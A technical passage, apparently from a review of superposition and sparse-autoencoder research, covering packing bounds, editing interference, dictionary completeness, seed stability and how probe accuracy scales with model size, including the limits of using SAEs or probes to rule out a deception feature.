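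The estimate of 40 million also extends the fitted curve far beyond the data, to more than 1,000 times the 32,000 vectors at which the experiment stopped. The estimate comes from a version of the formula with four fitted constants. The version with one constant also fits the data, with an average error of 8 per cent, but at an overlap of 0.0645 it gives about 2.2 billion directions, more than 50 times as many.

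Many more directions are known to fit than the number Guha calls an upper bound. In 1975 Philippe Delsarte and Jean-Marie Goethals extended the Kerdock construction to larger families, in which the differences between quadratic parts can have a rank below the full 12. Allowing ranks down to 8 gives about 3.5 × 10¹³ directions at width 4,096, with no overlap above 0.0625.

The estimates also vary among models of the same width. At width 4,096, they range from 1.8 million for Qwen 3 235B to 133 million for Mistral 7B, because the measured overlaps range from 0.049 to 0.070. The more a model's token vectors overlap, the higher its estimated capacity, whether or not the model can tolerate that much overlap among its features.

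Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a rule of thumb, that the absolute figures are unreliable, and that it is only a hypothesis that features overlap as much as token vectors do. Guha recommends using the estimates to compare models. But the comparisons depend on the same threshold, so they mostly rank models of equal width by how much their token vectors overlap.

### Interference when someone edits a feature

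Overlap can also interfere with attempts to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher adds δ to the value of feature j, which adds δaⱼ to the activations. If each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activations with its own direction, the reading of every other feature i changes by δ(aᵢ·aⱼ). Averaged over the choice of j, the squares of these unwanted changes sum to δ²(m−1) times the mean squared overlap.

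Miller and colleagues turn this into a limit on the change in a model's output. In their simplified model, a weighted sum of feature values determines the probability of each output. They compare the probabilities after a perfectly isolated edit with those after an actual edit. The average squared difference is at most a constant times the sum of the interference present before the edit and the total of the unwanted changes. Lower average overlap therefore gives a tighter limit.

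A penalty on overlap can substantially improve the guarantee only if the original directions overlap more than random ones. By the Welch bound, the squares of the unwanted changes add up to at least δ²(m−d)/d, which is 243δ² in the running case, and random directions already give 244δ². A typical single reading changes by only 0.016δ, but there are a million readings.

Miller and colleagues tested such a penalty on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They took an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its directions. They then inserted the SAE halfway through the model, froze the SAE's output matrix, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They did this with three penalty strengths and once with no penalty.

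For the main test, they found 12 latents that stood for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men or boys. Whenever the latent for the original name was active, they switched it off and switched on the latent for another name. They tried every combination, 3,960 in all. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name in 74.9 per cent of cases, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. Its accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In a similar test on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

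Other measures of side effects gave mixed results. One was the share of the original answer's text that survived the edit in the same order, which should be high because the edit is meant to change only the name. It was 76.3 per cent without a penalty, 74.6 and 73.0 per cent with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3 per cent with the strongest. Similarly, the edit changed the mix of active latents least under the strongest penalty, and more under the weaker penalties than under none. On these two measures, side effects did not fall steadily as overlap decreased.

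With the strongest penalty, the SAE also used only about two thirds as many latents as it did without one, so edits may have become cleaner partly because fewer latents represented similar things. The researchers also fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, so the results show that a model can adapt to directions that overlap less, but not how much interference an edit causes in the original model.

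Swapping first names is also an easy test of accuracy, because the answer to a word problem does not depend on the name. A harder test would edit a feature that affects the answer, such as a quantity, and check that the answer changes by the right amount and nothing else changes.

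## Judging whether a sparse dictionary is complete

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder must choose how many latents it has and then judge whether the resulting dictionary is complete. That judgement depends on what "complete" means, because a dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations well and still lack most of the layer's features.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A dictionary gives complete reconstruction if sums of a few of its directions rebuild the activations with almost no error. It has complete coverage if it contains a latent for every feature the model uses. It identifies the features if its directions are the model's own feature directions and not mixtures of them.

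Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete unless the number of active latents is limited. For example, in a layer of width 4,096, the coordinate axes and their opposites form a dictionary of 8,192 latents that reconstructs every activation vector exactly. But as many as 4,096 of those latents may be active at once, and none of them has to be a feature direction.

Even with such a limit, good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. In the running example, if all features are equally common and have the value 1 when active, each accounts for about a millionth of the variance in the activations. A dictionary that explains 99 per cent of the variance could therefore be missing 10,000 features. A feature active on one token in ten million would account for about five billionths of the variance, so its absence would not show up in any measure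 of total error.

A dictionary can also have good identification but poor coverage, or the reverse. It might match 60,000 feature directions exactly and lack the other 940,000. Or it might have a latent that is active on exactly the right inputs but whose direction is tilted towards a related feature.

### Why packing bounds give no stopping rule

Packing bounds limit how many near-orthogonal directions can fit in a layer, but they do not determine how many features the network stores there. At width 4,096, with no overlap above 0.1, the maximum is between 390 million and about 10²²⁰ directions. A layer could have 5,000 features or 100 million and be consistent with these bounds. An SAE with 65,536 latents is therefore not necessarily too small, even though it has far fewer latents than the lower bound.

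The bounds on the number of near-orthogonal features do not limit the size of a dictionary, because they apply only for a fixed maximum overlap, and two latents can overlap by as much as 0.99. A rule for when to stop adding latents has to be based on the activations, using what the dictionary fails to reconstruct and whether a second dictionary finds the same directions.

### What a one-step encoder can miss

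An SAE's encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds biases and sets most of the results to zero, so, as Vompa notes, it has the same limits as linear readout. Sparse recovery could do better with the same dictionary. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) study the difference between the encoder's latent values and the best sparse set of values. They call it the amortisation gap, because training the encoder once replaces a separate search for every input.

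The theorem shows that no encoder made of one linear step and one nonlinearity can recover every sparse list of feature values. It assumes that the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, that at least two features are active at once, and that there is enough width for sparse recovery to work.

The three directions at 120° in a plane show why. If the activation vector is (x₁, x₂) and no feature value is negative, the value of feature 1 is x₁ + x₂/√3 when features 1 and 2 are active, and x₁ − x₂/√3 when features 1 and 3 are active. A ReLU unit applies a single formula wherever its output is positive, so it cannot compute both.

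The theorem concerns exact values on every possible input, which is more than detection requires. In the running case, a simple cut-off detects nearly every typical set of 20 active features at width 4,096, even though the encoder's values would not be exact. An encoder can therefore have a non-zero gap and still miss almost no active features.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. When they gave each method the true directions, the values from an encoder with an extra hidden layer correlated nearly 10 per cent better with the true values than the standard encoder's did. A search that started from the standard encoder's output did best. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding, which also searches on every input during training, beat the SAE by about 10 per cent on both values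 and directions. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

The result was less clear on GPT-2. A language model wrote descriptions of 500 latents from each method, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict where the latents were active. Latents from the encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the standard SAE. But sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attributed to poor tuning.

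### Encoders that search

Some newer SAEs build the search into the encoder. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best fits the activations, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from an ordinary encoder's estimate and refines it by iterative hard thresholding. Each round resembles a round of iterative shrinkage-thresholding but keeps only the k largest values.

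Vompa compared these encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents and four times as many latents as dimensions. The rise in loss is how much worse the model performs when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
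| IHT, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Matching pursuit and IHT both helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the rise in loss by more than half, but 16 rounds of IHT made the rise larger. According to Vompa, this is because a few latent values in the language model are far larger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes the largest first. All the encoders explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance on Qwen3-4B, so variance explained does not show which one is better.

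These results measure reconstruction, which a search can improve without finding better features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. The features vary widely in frequency, and many are correlated or form hierarchies. Of the SAEs trained on these activations, each with 4,096 latents, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but their latents tracked the true features poorly. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. More overlap gives a search more ways to fit the activations with the wrong latents.

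One-step reading also does not appear to be the main obstacle on this benchmark. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is a perfect detector and missed or false detections lower the score. Logistic-regression probes, which are one-step readouts trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A one-step encoder could therefore have read those features much better than any SAE learned to.

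### When activations determine the directions

Activations alone can sometimes reveal the feature directions. Suppose a layer has at least three dimensions and two features are active on each input. Inputs with features 1 and 2 produce activations in one plane, and inputs with features 1 and 3 produce activations in another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. This works only because feature 1 occurs with different features on different inputs. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together in the same proportion, the activations would reveal only the direction of their sum.

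Low coherence is not enough to identify the feature directions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the familiar condition (2k−1)μ < 1 makes the feature values unique once the directions are known, but another set of directions might fit the activations equally well.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which the directions are unique too:

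- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k features with non-negative values.
- No list of up to 2k feature values nearly cancels out, which is the lower half of the restricted isometry property.
- For every set of k features, the inputs explore the full range of value combinations.

In that case, any other dictionary that meets the second condition and rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least k latents per input, whatever its size. If it has fewer latents than there are features, it must use at least 2k of them on some input.

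Peng and colleagues illustrate the drawback with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree alone, which requires both the invented word and a second word for "without the pavement".

Real text cannot satisfy the third condition in the running case, because no collection of text contains all 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20 features. A second theorem by the same researchers has weaker conditions. The dictionary can be too small to hold every feature and can rebuild the activations only approximately, as long as its error is within a constant factor of the best possible and it uses the right number of active latents. Whether one feature appears also must not depend too heavily on another. Under these conditions, the dictionary recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined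 frequency of the features left over once the most common ones have filled the dictionary.

The guarantee therefore covers common features first. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary of a million latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of a thousand features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations, so training can probably recover more than the theorem guarantees.

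Other guarantees rest on different assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input has at most one, and no two feature directions overlap positively. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method that adjusts the biases can recover all the features in a statistical model with more features than dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have little understanding of whether the dictionaries SAEs learn in practice meet these conditions.

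Hierarchies break uniqueness even with unlimited data. Suppose "golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is, with values z₂ and z₁. For any positive λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

Both sides use two latents that are active on the same inputs, but their directions for "golden retriever" differ. The activations cannot show which direction is right. A detector would work equally well with either, but editing the model by adding a₂ − λa₁ would also weaken "dog".

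### When features and latents do not match one to one

The number of latents in a trained SAE can be higher or lower than the number of features. Splitting occurs when several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE. Absorption occurs when a broad latent does not activate on inputs where a narrower one does. For example, a latent for "starts with L" may not activate on "lion" because a latent for "lion" already encodes the first letter.

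Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. In the smallest SAE for Google's gemini-embedding-2, the latent for inputs beginning with "a" was active on 96 per cent of those beginning with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24 per cent of them, and a new latent covered most of the "ab" inputs. The new latent's direction was a mixture of "ab" and "a".

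The latent for "a" recovered in the largest SAEs. The dip also disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result largely from too strict a limit on active latents. If so, it isn't evidence that features divide endlessly. These results are for embedding models, and SAEs on the inner layers of a language model may behave differently.

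Features that need more than one direction, such as circles, also break the match between latents and features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into two statistically independent parts or two parts that never occur together. To find these features, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, the groups included circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. A circle needs only two dimensions, but an SAE that must keep few latents active represents it with many latents, each covering a short arc.

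Curved features could waste much of a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If every feature is a single direction, the best choice is to give one latent to each of the most common features. But if extra latents keep reducing the error on a common curved feature, adding them there can reduce error more than giving a rare feature its first latent. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

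Whether extra latents keep reducing the loss depends on the shape of the curve. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a plain circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, but when the distance from the centre also varied, extra latents soon stopped helping. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues describe them as closer to cones, so the second, harmless case may be the realistic one. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, because nobody knows how common real features are or what shapes they have.

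### Error that remains as dictionaries grow

In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and studied how the error fell as dictionaries grew. The best fit was a power law plus a constant, which suggests that some error would remain at any size. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet the same year found that SAEs learned features for things such as cities and chemical elements roughly in order of how often they occurred. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), the source for both findings here, then examines the part that SAEs leave unexplained, or "dark matter".

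They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activation vectors. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activations. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about constant.

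Features that an SAE has yet to learn should appear mainly in the predictable part of the error, because that part shrinks when the SAE learns more. Consistent with this, a new SAE trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable error.

A weak encoder does not seem to explain the floor, since replacing the encoder with a search on each input reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Tokens that a small SAE reconstructs badly are also usually ones that a large SAE reconstructs badly. The makeup of the nonlinear error is still unknown. It could be curved features, dense activity that no sparse dictionary can represent, or mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. A floor therefore shows that reconstruction is incomplete, but not how many features are missing.

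In more recent experiments, dictionaries were still gaining coverage at the largest sizes tested. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs with up to 131,072 latents had about as many broad latents as smaller SAEs, and a longer tail of rare ones.

### Disagreement between training runs

If an SAE found every feature, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

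Separate training runs shared 42 per cent of their latents for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160m, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so a single run misses features that other runs find.

The overlap between two runs gives an unreliable estimate of the total number of features. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the share of marked animals in a second catch. For Pythia, it gives 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features, assuming that every feature is equally likely to turn up in each run. The true number is higher if common features turn up more easily, and lower if many unshared latents are arbitrary mixtures.

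Agreement across seeds also fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for an older design that penalises the sum of latent values instead of fixing how many are active. High agreement does not prove that the dictionary is complete, since agreement between small SAEs can be high because they all learn the same common features.

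Peng and colleagues report much greater stability. Of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70 per cent had a match in every larger SAE, also at a cosine of 0.7. This test is easier to pass because it compares only the rebuilding directions and looks for the latents of a small dictionary in much larger ones. More common latents were more likely to persist. The two studies are compatible if training reliably finds common features and the rest of the dictionary depends on chance.

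### Random directions and known features

An SAE can score well on standard tests even when its directions have barely moved from their random starting values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with restricted versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values throughout training. Another, the "soft-frozen" version, could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

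With 160 active latents on Gemma, one type of ordinary SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79 per cent, and the fully frozen version 58 per cent. Another type scored 0.90 in its ordinary form and 0.88 when soft-frozen on how well a latent's activity can be predicted from a written description of it. In a test of editing single facts, such as the country a city is in, the soft-frozen version did as well as the ordinary SAE, while the fully frozen version scored about 0.6, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary SAE.

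The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, enough to reach an overlap of about 0.6 with any chosen feature direction, whereas random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically overlap by only 0.02. The close scores therefore show that these tests cannot distinguish an accurate direction from one that is 53° away, not that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. This matters for claims that an SAE has identified a model's features.

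The same researchers also tested recovery with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at once. When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in real SAEs, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

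This setting is much harsher than the running case. By the basis pursuit formula quoted earlier, even a decoder that knew the directions would need a width of about 200 to find the active features, twice what was available. TopK's success is striking because it learned the directions in a setting where reading the exact values was probably impossible. The other designs' failures are weaker evidence about wide layers, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found imperfect recovery in a more forgiving setting. All their features were true linear directions, so curved or nonlinear features cannot be the only reason SAEs are imperfect.

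### Checks to run

No single check covers all three meanings of "complete". Most are better at exposing a gap than at ruling one out.

| Check | Sign of a problem | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the dictionary with the number of active latents fixed | The error keeps falling, so the smaller dictionary lacked something | Rare features barely affect the error |
| Keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a search | The error falls sharply, so the encoder missed better sets of latents | The dictionary may lack features |
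| Retrain with several seeds and match the latents | Many interpretable latents have no match | Every run may miss the same rare features |
| Compare with frozen and soft-frozen versions | The scores are close, so the test cannot certify directions | Accurate directions may cover only some features |
| Train on artificial data with the layer's width, sparsity and range of frequencies | The method misses known features | Real features may be harder to find |
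| Look for latents that track properties in labelled text | A probe reads a property well, but no latent tracks it | Nobody has labelled every property |
| Group latents with similar directions | Large groups suggest splitting or a curved feature | Absorption can still hide part of a feature |

The number of active latents should be the same in every comparison, because changing it alone alters splitting, agreement between seeds and reconstruction. Where possible, latents should be matched by activity as well as direction, because the two methods can give different results. For SAEs with 4,096 latents on gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues found persistent matches for 73 per cent of latents by direction but 60 per cent by activity.

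A probe may be able to read a property that the network never uses, as with the ANDs that probes can read from networks with random weights. So if a probe can read a property that no latent tracks, the dictionary isn't always missing a feature of the model.

### Which claims need a complete dictionary

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. To detect a topic, a researcher needs one latent that is active on the right inputs, and can measure its misses and false alarms on labelled text. To edit a behaviour, a researcher needs a direction that changes it without too many side effects, as in the experiments that swapped first names in word problems. Either can be tested on its own, so the thousands of features missing from the dictionary don't matter. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, despite the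 documented failures.

Completeness matters when a claim covers everything in the layer. For example, a list of latents may not fully explain an output, since the unexplained error may also contribute. Similarly, switching off a latent may not remove a piece of knowledge, since other latents or the error may still carry it. Claims that something is absent are the most demanding. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier interpretability researchers hoped that listing all of a model's features could show that it "will never lie".

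Failing to find a latent for deception is evidence that the feature is absent only if the dictionary would probably have contained such a latent. A researcher can estimate that probability by taking known features of similar frequency and strength and counting how many have a latent. Suppose 43 per cent do, as for TopK in the test with varied frequencies, and the researcher initially thinks the deception feature is as likely to exist as not. Finding no latent then lowers the probability that it exists only from 50 to 36 per cent. If 8 per cent of the known features have a latent, the probability falls only to 48 per cent.

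A dangerous feature may well be rare in the text used to train the SAE, and SAEs recover rare features worst. Adding text in which the feature should be active can help, and a supervised probe is a useful second check if labelled examples exist. Even a complete dictionary for one layer that contained no deception feature would not prove that the model never lies, because later layers could produce a lie by combining ordinary features.

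## What the limits imply for larger models

The limits in the earlier sections change at very different rates as a layer gets wider. When features far outnumber the layer's d dimensions, their average squared overlap is close to 1/d, so doubling the width halves it. In the typical case, the number of features that can be active at once grows roughly in proportion to d, while the number of directions that fit at a fixed overlap grows exponentially. Whether a larger model is easier to interpret depends on how many features it represents and how many of them are active at once, and nobody knows how either number changes with width.

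### The running case at larger widths

The first case keeps the number of features at a million and the number active at once at 20. The table assumes random directions. The fourth column uses Vompa's formula with a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, and the last column uses the construction that chooses directions one at a time.

| Width | Typical overlap | Typical interference, 20 active | Features that can be active at once | Directions that fit at overlap 0.1, at least |
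|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.070 | 26 | 3.9 × 10⁸ |
| 8,192 | 0.0110 | 0.049 | 53 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 16,384 | 0.0078 | 0.035 | 107 | 1.9 × 10³⁵ |

A layer of width 4,096 already handles this case, so widening it to 16,384 makes the readings more accurate. At the same 1 per cent failure rate, the permitted error can fall from 0.43 to 0.22.

Larger models probably represent more features, so suppose instead that each doubling of the width doubles the number of active features and multiplies the total by ten. A layer of width 16,384 then has 100 million features, with 80 active at once. Typical interference stays at 0.07 because it depends only on the ratio of active features to width. The bound on the chance of a failed reading rises from 0.0015 per cent to 0.15 per cent, which is still small. The hundredfold increase in features matters little because the required width grows with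 the logarithm of their number.

The number of active features matters much more. If it quadruples each time the width doubles, 320 features are active at width 16,384. That is three times as many as the layer can handle, even with only a million features in total, and typical interference doubles to 0.14. A larger layer therefore has less interference than a smaller one only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width.

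The worst-case guarantee improves more slowly with width. Kerdock directions exist at widths that are powers of four, and at width 16,384 there are 134 million of them, with overlaps of at most 1/128. They keep every error below 0.5 for any set of up to 63 active features, compared with 31 at width 4,096, so quadrupling the width only about doubles the number. With 80 active features, the limit on interference is 0.63, so the guarantee no longer holds. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues implies that no other arrangement can maintain the guarantee indefinitely as d grows if k grows in proportion to it. A wider model therefore helps less with probes that must work against an adversary than with probes that must work on ordinary text.

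### Ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions

According to a calculation posted on an online forum, ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions (the width of some large open models) interfere less than 100,000 in 768 dimensions (the width of GPT-2). Interference here means each direction's largest overlap with any other, averaged over all directions.

The conclusion is correct, since the average largest overlap is about 0.083 for the wider layer's ten trillion directions and 0.16 for the narrower layer's 100,000. The largest overlap grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of directions, so the extra width reduces it more than having a hundred million times as many directions increases it. The wider layer also does better on readout. By Vompa's formula, with a permitted error of 0.5, it can have 29 of its ten trillion features active at once, while the narrower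 layer can have five of its 100,000.

But the wider layer has less capacity relative to its width. If the number of active features grew in proportion to d, the five in GPT-2 would become 53, and the layer with ten trillion features could not read them all reliably.

Ten trillion near-orthogonal directions would fit in a model of that width, but the model could not learn a separate feature for each one. Its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold about 1.1 trillion bits. That is about a ninth of a bit per feature, too little to specify what each direction means.

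The Kerdock directions are a counterexample to the forum post's further claim that careful placement of the directions would gain almost nothing over random placement. At width 4,096, there are 8.4 million Kerdock directions with no overlap above 0.0156. Among the same number of random directions, each direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.084, more than five times as high.

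### Does interference explain why larger models do better?

A language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls smoothly as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that an important reason is that features interfere less with each other in larger models.

Their evidence starts with a version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses 10,240 feature values into 8 to 1,024 numbers, then reconstructs the values with a ReLU. Some features are much more common than others, and about one is active on each input. They control superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature vectors and leaves the network representing only the most common features, with little overlap. A reversed version pushes every vector towards length 1, so the network represents all the features along overlapping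 directions.

With little superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out, so it depends on how common those features are. It follows a power law in the width d only if the feature frequencies also follow a power law. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for all three frequency patterns tested, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

The Welch bound suggests why loss falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the layer's width. When one feature is active, it adds interference of about 1/√d to the readings of the others. A negative bias of about that size can remove most of the interference, but it also lowers the active feature's reading by the same amount. With or without the bias, the squared error is of order 1/d. The argument fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. Most of the layer's capacity then goes to the common features,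 and the loss falls faster than 1/d.

To test the idea on language models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. They measured the overlap between the output vectors that four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, use to score each possible next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy to fit a line to. They also fitted the models' losses on four datasets with the formula C/dᵅ plus a separate constant for each combination of family and dataset. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

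Neither result is much evidence about the cause. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so that pattern would be expected even if interference had no effect on the loss. The exponent is hard to interpret because wider models are also deeper and have more parameters. In DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the parameter count grows as about the 2.5th power of the width, and the loss falls as about the 0.35th power of the parameter count. Multiplying the two gives an exponent of 0.88 for width, regardless of what makes the loss fall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes a separate loss, and they expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

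*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) separates these effects by fitting the losses of the Pythia models with one term each for width, depth and training time. The losses agree well with a width term that falls as 1/d. But this term is what remains after subtracting the fitted depth term, so the agreement doesn't establish the cause. Shi and colleagues likewise say that the measurements do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network, and they call for direct tests of interference. For example, one could change the overlaps at a fixed width and depth and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

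The toy model behaves differently when the layer is too narrow. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it on 10,000 equally common features with about 50 active at once. At small widths, the network represented some features and dropped others, even though all were equally useful. It represented every feature, and its loss fell as 1/d, only above a critical width of order k ln(m/k), the same expression that appears in sparse recovery.

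Above the critical width, the squared error per active feature is about

2σ² · (k/d) · ln(m/k),

where σ² is the variance of a feature's value when it is active. For the running case, with active values spread evenly between 0 and 2, this gives 0.035 at width 4,096 and 0.009 at width 16,384. Leaving a feature out costs 1.33. If k grows in proportion to d, however, the error does not shrink with width at all. This agrees with the calculation for linear probes, although here the network learned its own directions and biases.

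### The case that scale helps

If the number of active features grows slowly, larger models should have less interference between features, and simple probes should work better. Guha found smaller overlaps between token vectors in wider models, though few of those models were wider than 6,000 dimensions. The best evidence comes from probes trained on models of many sizes.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families. For each of six tasks, such as telling true statements from false ones or spotting harmful requests, they created as many as a million labelled examples. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so that a probe could not succeed by using topic or style. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks two random examples, one from each class, in the wrong order, so guessing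 scores 0.5.

With a million labels, the error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. Larger models also needed far fewer labels to get halfway from guessing to their best score, with 240 for the largest compared with 8,200 for the smallest. The error fell as a power of model size on every task and in every model family.

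This is strong evidence that the properties people want to monitor become easier to read as models grow, but weaker evidence that reduced interference is the reason. A small model may never have learned where a particular person was born, in which case no probe could read it. Doubling model size also multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family but by 0.93 in the Ministral-3 family. The 1/d rule for overlaps is the same for every family, so it can't explain this difference by itself.

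Other studies also found that probes work better on larger models, with one exception. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes for grammatical sentences on 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13 per cent of the datasets for the smallest of 25 models, Pythia-14m, and on 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor of success. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a plateau for probes that read associations the model has to learn from the prompt. In the Pythia family, their accuracy was close to chance at 160 and 410 million parameters and much higher, between 0.65 and 0.71, at every size from one billion up. For some properties, then, increasing model size improves probe accuracy only until the model can do the task.

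Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. They ran the same ten million tokens through both models and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. Untrained networks had very few matches, with no trend as they grew. In trained language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as roughly the 0.5th to 0.7th power of the total number of neurons, so larger models had more matched neurons but a smaller share of them. The matched neurons also became more selective, with more of them responding to a single concept.

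But an exponent below 1 means that the matched neurons made up a shrinking share of the network as models grew. Between the smallest and largest language models, the number of neurons rose about fiftyfold, from 40,000 to 2 million. At those exponents, the number of matched neurons rises seven- to fifteenfold, and their share falls by between two thirds and six sevenths. The rest of the neurons remained less selective, so a larger model has more neurons that a person can interpret and many more that a person can't. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the most useful features have nearly dedicated neurons and the other features share neurons.

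### The case that scale hurts

A complete dictionary needs a latent for every feature, and a larger model probably has more features. The additional features are likely to be rare. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, when features differed in frequency, the network represented the common ones first and added rarer ones as its width grew. SAEs are worst at recovering rare features, so the features a larger model adds may be the hardest to find.

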